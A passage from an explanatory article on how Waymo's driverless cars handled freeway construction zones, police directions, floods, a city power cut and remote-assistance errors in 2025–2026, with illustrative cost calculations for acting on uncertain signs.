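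*Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) reports that a Bay Area rider filmed a car driving through cones in a construction zone, with what appeared to be police vehicles behind it. The rider saw construction signs and flashing lights go by while the car accelerated. Whatever made the car enter the zone, it did not slow down in response to these further cues that it was in the wrong place.

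### The June remedy and the autumn entries

Waymo described its remedy in the amended version of *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, dated 2 July. New software addressed both stated causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. The cars would also slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance and to let remote assistance staff do more if a car entered one.

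A car that slows down when it suspects a closure limits the harm from missing one, because it reacts before it is certain. The drawback is that a few stray cones on the hard shoulder could make it slow down in fast traffic.

Cars began to receive the software on 16 June, and the whole driverless fleet had it by 29 June. Waymo started to resume freeway trips on 25 June. Eight more entries followed between 1 October and 6 November. They involved both Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and its sixth, which the June recall did not cover, so some may not have been failures of the June software. The count starts on 1 October, so it does not cover the cars' performance over the summer.

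Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so recognition was still part of the problem. Waymo intended its 6 November update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The wording suggests that the aim was more to keep cars away from closures, perhaps by rerouting them, than to improve what they did on reaching one. Three days after the update, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

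Those three cars appear to be the ones that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reported at one closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. At least 15 of the 24 entries in the table happened on just three days. The cars run the same software, so if one misses a closure, the next is likely to miss it too. Some of the later entries might not have happened if the first car to enter had warned the others. But the warning would have to spread quickly. HERE's design for learning signs from passing cars processes data daily, which would have been too late to help on 9 November.

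California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before they can return. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. It also suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country.

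Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. At the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways. This prevents them from entering more freeway closures but does not make them better at recognising or obeying a closure, and city streets also have cones and closed lanes.

The map's part in these failures is unclear. The June filing lists only the driving software as the recalled equipment, although Waymo has named a map in a recall before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists both a software release and an outdated map version. Waymo's interim response to its 2026 flood recall also included new maps, according to NHTSA. But a map can contribute to a failure without being defective. If the map showed the closed lane as an ordinary lane, which it was until the crew put out the cones, it may have strongly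 biased the planner toward treating the lane as open. The filing does not specify whether the cars' maps contained the planned closures, or how heavily the planner weighted the map.

### Directions from police officers

In November 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass a police *traffic break*, in which officers slow or stop the traffic behind them so that crews can work on the road ahead. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that a patrol car usually switches on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane. There may be no sign, cone or hand signal. The lights and the weaving are the instruction, so a list of known signs and gestures would not include it.

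Officers had stopped traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco so that debris could be cleared. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car went back to waiting with everyone else. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Potter dates the incident to 6 November, while Rivers puts it on the day after the three cars entered the construction zone, which would be 10 November.

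The car may have mistaken the patrol cars for ordinary stopped vehicles and looked for a way round them, or it may have recognised a police operation and misjudged what the officers wanted. Its hesitation fits either explanation. In both cases, the other drivers' behaviour was useful evidence that the gap beside the police cars was closed to traffic. Nobody in the front row had driven through it, as someone probably would have if it were open.

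After a collision, Waymo filed another recall on the same day as 26E086, over junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers's article summarises the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the accounts suggest that the car stopped applying the officer's instruction when it could no longer detect the officer.

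If so, the car registered the directive but failed to retain it long enough, rather than missing it or giving something else priority. Software that relied on the current camera image would resume following the traffic light once the officer was no longer visible, and a green light would then send the car into the traffic the officer was letting through. This reverses the legal order of precedence, in which an officer's directions override a traffic light.

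The obvious fix is to store the officer's order, as several production cars do with signs, but the designer must choose how long to keep it. A 12-metre bus moving at 3 metres a second blocks a narrow line of sight for about four seconds, so a car that dropped the order after two seconds would set off while the bus was still in the way. A car that never dropped it could wait at the junction long after the officer had left. An order to stop should probably be kept longer than an order to go, because waiting too long usually causes only a delay. The car could also look for evidence that the officer has left, such as cross traffic obeying the lights again.

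Waymo finished installing its update for this fault on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026), from the small local news site The Phoenix Focal, describes a later incident in which a driverless Waymo drove through police tape around a crash investigation on the evening of Friday 20 November. A car with the repairs for hand signals and closed freeway lanes could still make this mistake, because tape is a different kind of police directive. Software that ignores thin objects such as blowing litter to avoid needless braking might also ignore tape, but the report does not establish whether that happened here.

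Making the cars follow more hand signals is also risky because, as Hogan points out, the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo says that none of the closed-lane entries led to a collision or an injury, and it defends the cars by citing their overall crash record. The company claims more than 170 million driverless miles and 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. When it announced the school bus recall, Waymo said it had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

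These crash figures are relevant because most traffic rules exist mainly to prevent injuries. But the figures don't measure how often cars disobey instructions. If a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, its miles still count as crash-free. Rare situations also have little effect on an average over 170 million miles, so a car could be much safer than a human driver overall but worse at handling closed lanes.

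Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers at closed lanes would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered. The eight entries between 1 October and 6 November would be an error rate of 0.8% if the cars encountered 1,000 closures in that period, but 0.008% if they encountered 100,000. The published accounts of the recalls don't give the number of closures or an error rate for human drivers, who also sometimes drive into closed lanes.

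Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing does not include the figures. The comparison would not settle what Waymo should do, because a faulty release can make thousands of cars repeat the same error. Waymo can also correct all of those cars within days, which nobody can do with human drivers.

Recall reports are also much more likely to show false rejections than false acceptances. A robotaxi that stops for a fake closure usually just holds up traffic, and a delay is less likely to count as a safety defect than driving through a work zone. If an update made the cars obey more closures, both real and fake, the recall reports would probably show only the improvement on real ones.

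## What to do while doubt remains

A car approaching a doubtful sign can't put off the decision until it is certain, because keeping the same speed is also a decision. The car may have good reason to obey a sign that is probably false. In the earlier example with the freshly surveyed map, the car should usually slow down even though a camera reading of 30 left only a 16% probability that the limit had dropped from 50 to 30.

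### Comparing the costs of the two errors

The two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm. Let C_slow be the cost of slowing down for a limit that isn't real, and C_fast the cost of ignoring a real limit and unknowingly speeding. If the lower limit is real with probability p, the expected costs are:

- slowing down: (1 − p) × C_slow
- keeping the same speed: p × C_fast

Slowing down is therefore the better choice when

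p > C_slow ÷ (C_slow + C_fast)

Suppose the penalty is 1 for slowing needlessly and 20 for speeding unknowingly. The car should then slow down if the probability that it would otherwise be speeding is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. At 16%, the expected penalty is 0.84 for slowing down and 3.2 for keeping the same speed, so the car should slow down.

On a motorway, where sudden braking is dangerous, C_slow might be 10. This raises the threshold to about 33%, so a 16% chance that the sign is real no longer justifies braking suddenly. If the car slows gradually instead, C_slow might be only 2. The threshold is then about 9%, ignoring the few extra seconds above the limit when the sign is real, so the car should still ease off at 16%.

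The same rule makes the car cautious about signs that raise the limit. For example, it may read 80 on a road with a mapped limit of 50. If wrongly driving at 80 is 20 times as bad as wrongly staying at 50, the car should stay at 50 until it is more than 95% sure the limit is 80.

The harms are harder to estimate than the probabilities. Needless slowing mostly harms passengers and following drivers, while much of the harm from speeding falls on pedestrians. A company that hears mainly from its passengers could easily set C_slow too high. The harms also vary by place. If the harm from speeding is set at 200 outside a school instead of 20, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

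### Why the stricter value is often right, and how people can exploit it

The most-restrictive rule gives roughly the same result without calculating probabilities. When a map and a camera disagree about the speed limit, the lower limit usually has more than a 5% chance of being right, so following it is usually the better choice. The rule fails when the lower limit is almost impossible, such as 5 mph on a motorway, or when slowing down is itself dangerous.

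Favoring caution also makes cars easy to disrupt. If ignoring a real sign is 20 times as bad as obeying a fake one, and leaving misreadings aside, a car should obey a surprising lower limit unless fakes outnumber real ones by more than 20 to 1. One convincing fake sign could therefore slow every car in a fleet, even though each car made a sensible choice. The calculation also treats the number of fakes as fixed, but people may put up more once they see that the cars obey them.

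In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes members of a group called Safe Street Rebel doing this to an empty car, which flashed its side lights orange and stayed where it was. The group did this dozens of times over a few months to protest the testing of driverless cars on city streets. Each car was supposed to stay put until someone removed the cone.

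Waymo and its competitor Cruise did not respond to questions about why this worked. Mission Local reported that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral candidate who had studied similar behaviour using open-source data, told KQED that developers make the software very conservative because a safety violation would be serious. As a result, a car may fail to drive normally even when it is safe.

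A plausibility check could show that a cone on the hood does not mark a closed road, because the cone moves with the car. The car might still be right to stop, since the cone could block a sensor or fall off in front of a cyclist. A human driver would get out and remove the cone, but an empty car has no one to do that, so this simple trick can block a lane for much longer than a needless stop normally would.

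The cars needed to distinguish better between real and false restrictions, and making them more or less cautious in general would not achieve that. In the six months before the article, San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations. Some cars did not move for emergency crews, while others drove through yellow emergency tape.

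### Looking again, slowing down and changing route

A car that doubts a sign loses almost nothing by continuing to look while it still has room to brake. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h reads a 30 km/h sign from 80 metres away. Braking gently at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 41 metres to slow to 30 km/h, so it can look for about 2.8 seconds before it has to start braking. More images of the same sign add little, so the car should look for a matching sign on the other side of the road or for workers and cones further ahead.

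Slowing down gives the car more time to resolve the doubt. It covers 100 metres in 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h and in 12 seconds at 30 km/h. Slowing also reduces the harm if the limit turns out to be real, even if the car has only slowed to 40 km/h. The drawback is a small delay, or a larger risk where the traffic behind is fast.

If a road ahead may be closed, the car can take another route. This works best before the last turning ahead of the closure, so the car needs early information. San Francisco's emergency management and fire departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representative would not commit to doing so.

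Rerouting works less well when the same problem affects many streets at once. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo trip across San Francisco during a storm on 18 November 2026. The passenger reported that it took an hour and a half, and the car pulled over about ten times as it came to flooded streets.

### Slowing down when the car should stop

Slowing down can be the wrong compromise between stopping and driving on. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio during extreme weather and reports no injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect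 is that its cars may slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Slowing from 50 to 40 where the speed limit may be 30 removes part of the danger. Slowing down helps much less at a possible road closure, because a car that drives slowly past a "Road closed" sign is still on the closed road. The car faces the same kind of decision at a flood, although a flood is not a directive. A car can lose control in deep water even at low speed, so driving in slowly removes much less of the danger.

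Suppose we rate the harm of stopping needlessly at 10, driving slowly through shallow water at 1, and driving into deep water at 100 at full speed or 95 at low speed. With these illustrative ratings, the car should stop if the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 10%. Slowing down on the approach is still useful because it makes stopping easier and gives the car time to judge the depth, which it should do before entering the water.

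Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, which may be why the problem arose on higher-speed roads, although Waymo did not explain the software's behavior in its filing. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off such roads where and when flooding was more likely. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

The opposite problem occurred in the November storm, when a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street in San Francisco and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The woman who filmed it said it was the shallowest flooded lane. Other drivers had to veer into deeper water to get around the car, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Stopping may have protected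 the Waymo, but it increased the risk to other drivers.

### Where to stop

Stopping is only safe in a suitable place. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Most people would agree that a car has reached this state if it pulls into a parking space, but they might not if it waits in a traffic lane.

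The law professor Bryant Walker Smith wants SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, to set minimum requirements. A level 4 vehicle has to handle failures and stop safely by itself within its approved conditions, while a level 3 vehicle can rely on a person to take over. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for help in a way that a human driver would not.

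The right place to wait also depends on how long the doubt will last. If an answer is expected in five seconds and the traffic behind is slow, the car can reasonably wait where it is. After a minute, it should be looking for a place to pull over. Pulling over becomes harder once other vehicles have closed in around the car, so it should start looking before it is clear whether the wait will be long.

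### Asking a person

Remote assistance lets the car draw on human judgement, and it works well when only a few cars need help at once. But on 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city, leaving many cars needing help for the same reason.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

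The cars stopped 1,593 times in the affected area, according to Waymo data reported by The Voice of San Francisco. A company spokesperson said just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once, though some accounts give 1,593 as the number of stalled cars. KQED describes stoppages of two minutes or more.

Waymo told the city that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If each answer took one minute, 70 operators could answer 70 requests a minute. If 800 cars asked at the same moment, the last would wait more than 11 minutes, even if no other car in the country needed help. By then, the first cars could have reached another dark junction and asked again. (The one-minute figure is illustrative, and the real requests were spread over hours.)

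Staffing based on average demand assumes that cars need help at different times and for different reasons. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason, so one piece of information could help them all. If a car receives data showing that the power is out across the district, it can treat a dark signal as part of the outage and apply its four-way stop rule. Waymo's first planned change was to give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

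A car should also consider the length of the queue before it asks. In the example with a 16% chance that the 30 limit was real, slowing down had an expected loss of 0.84, so even a perfect answer could save no more than that. If waiting in a traffic lane adds a loss of 0.5 a minute, an answer that takes longer than about 1.7 minutes isn't worth waiting for. In that case, the car should act on its best guess or find somewhere to pull over. Waymo said its confirmation checks were a precaution from its early deployment, and that it was adapting them to a larger fleet.

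The delays also affected emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports in its summary of the March hearing that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to connect emergency services that call these hotlines to a person within 30 seconds. The law does not set a time limit for answering the cars' own requests.

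Waymo had at least 62 cars retrieved manually, and emergency crews had to move two. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Before Waymo published its account, Smith proposed that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly, or that the cars might have rejected every suggestion staff made. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which would make it inefficient to answer requests in order of arrival, because a car at the front of a jam has to move before the cars behind it can.

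More operators would shorten the queue but could not solve every problem. The power cut could also have disabled the mobile networks that the cars use to contact staff. Even when staff can reach a car, moving it safely from a distance can be hard. During the November flood, a passenger on Fell Street was transferred to three specialists, who needed half an hour to move the car remotely to the right-hand lane.

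### When the person gives the wrong answer

A quick answer can also be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as the law required.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports preliminary findings that an automated car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

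The car responded correctly to the directive until a person in remote assistance gave it a wrong answer. The software fix in Waymo's school bus recall addressed a different fault.

An answer from a person is evidence, and the car should weigh it against what its own sensors detect. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If an agent answers "No", there is still about a 16% chance that the signals are active. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever that chance is above about 1%, so a single "No" is not enough for it to pass.

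With these illustrative figures, a second "No" would reduce the probability to about 0.4%, which is low enough for the car to go. But the two agents' errors may not be independent, for example if glare hides the lights in a video they both see. A second agent should at least receive a different camera view, and should not see the first agent's answer.

The wording of the question can also make the answer ambiguous. "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, that its lights are off, or that the agent can't see them. Separate questions about the bus, the lights and the stop arms would be clearer, and agents need a way to answer "cannot tell". The car should treat that answer as a reason to stay where it is.

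Other drivers made the scene more misleading. Three cars had passed the bus before the Waymo sent its question, and a fourth passed before the agent answered. An agent who saw them could have concluded that the bus was not loading children, although the NTSB has not established whether this happened. Another car followed the Waymo past the bus, making six vehicles in total.

The car may not have needed to ask a human for help. A school bus usually finishes loading and leaves within a few minutes, which settles the question. Waiting that long does little harm, and the car can still ask if the bus is there much later. During the power cut, by contrast, a signal could stay dark for hours, and waiting cars made the congestion worse.

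Remote assistance should therefore have less power to lift a restriction than to add one. If an agent tells a moving car to stop, the car can usually comply at once if the place is safe. If an agent tells a stopped car to pass a bus whose stop arms the car can still detect, the car should ask for further confirmation. A car with a faulty detector could then refuse correct advice and remain stuck, so staff need a way to override the car after a more careful check.

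### Withdrawing from a road or a city

If the cars repeatedly make the wrong choice in some situation, the company can keep them out of it. Waymo did this with roads at risk of flooding in April 2026 and with freeways in May and November.

Withdrawing cars from freeways affects many trips that would have gone well. Curry (2026) points out in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that diverted routes can make rides longer and may put off commuters. Suppose one freeway trip in a thousand meets a closed lane, and avoiding the freeway adds ten minutes to each trip. Passengers then lose about 167 hours for every closed lane the fleet avoids. That may be worthwhile if the cars often drive into work zones, but it is a lot of time to lose to prevent a rare error.

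Operators can also pause service before a hazard arrives. On 18 November, stalled cars were already blocking streets in San Francisco when Waymo suspended its service. St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that the company agreed to pause operations in the city from Monday 23 November, before the next storm. An early pause lets the cars park before the roads flood, but it depends on a forecast and cancels trips even if the storm is mild. Power cuts and crashes usually come without a forecast, so cars already on the road still need a safe way to respond.

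A car that avoids freeways has to use city streets, where there are fewer high-speed work zones but more pedestrians, junctions and school buses.
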